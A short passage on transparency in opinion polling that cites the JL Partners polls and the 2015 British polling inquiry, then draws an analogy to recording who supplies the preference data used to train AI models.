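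McCapra notes that nobody had suggested the JL Partners polls were inaccurate, although readers didn't know who was behind them. Disclosure rules wouldn't have changed the answers, but they would have given readers a reason to examine the choice of questions more closely.

British pollsters were already publishing their methods in 2015, but their polls were still wrong. But because the companies gave Sturgis and colleagues their data, the inquiry could trace most of the error to unrepresentative samples. If a model served some group badly, researchers could not investigate its preference data in the same way unless the developer had recorded who made the choices.
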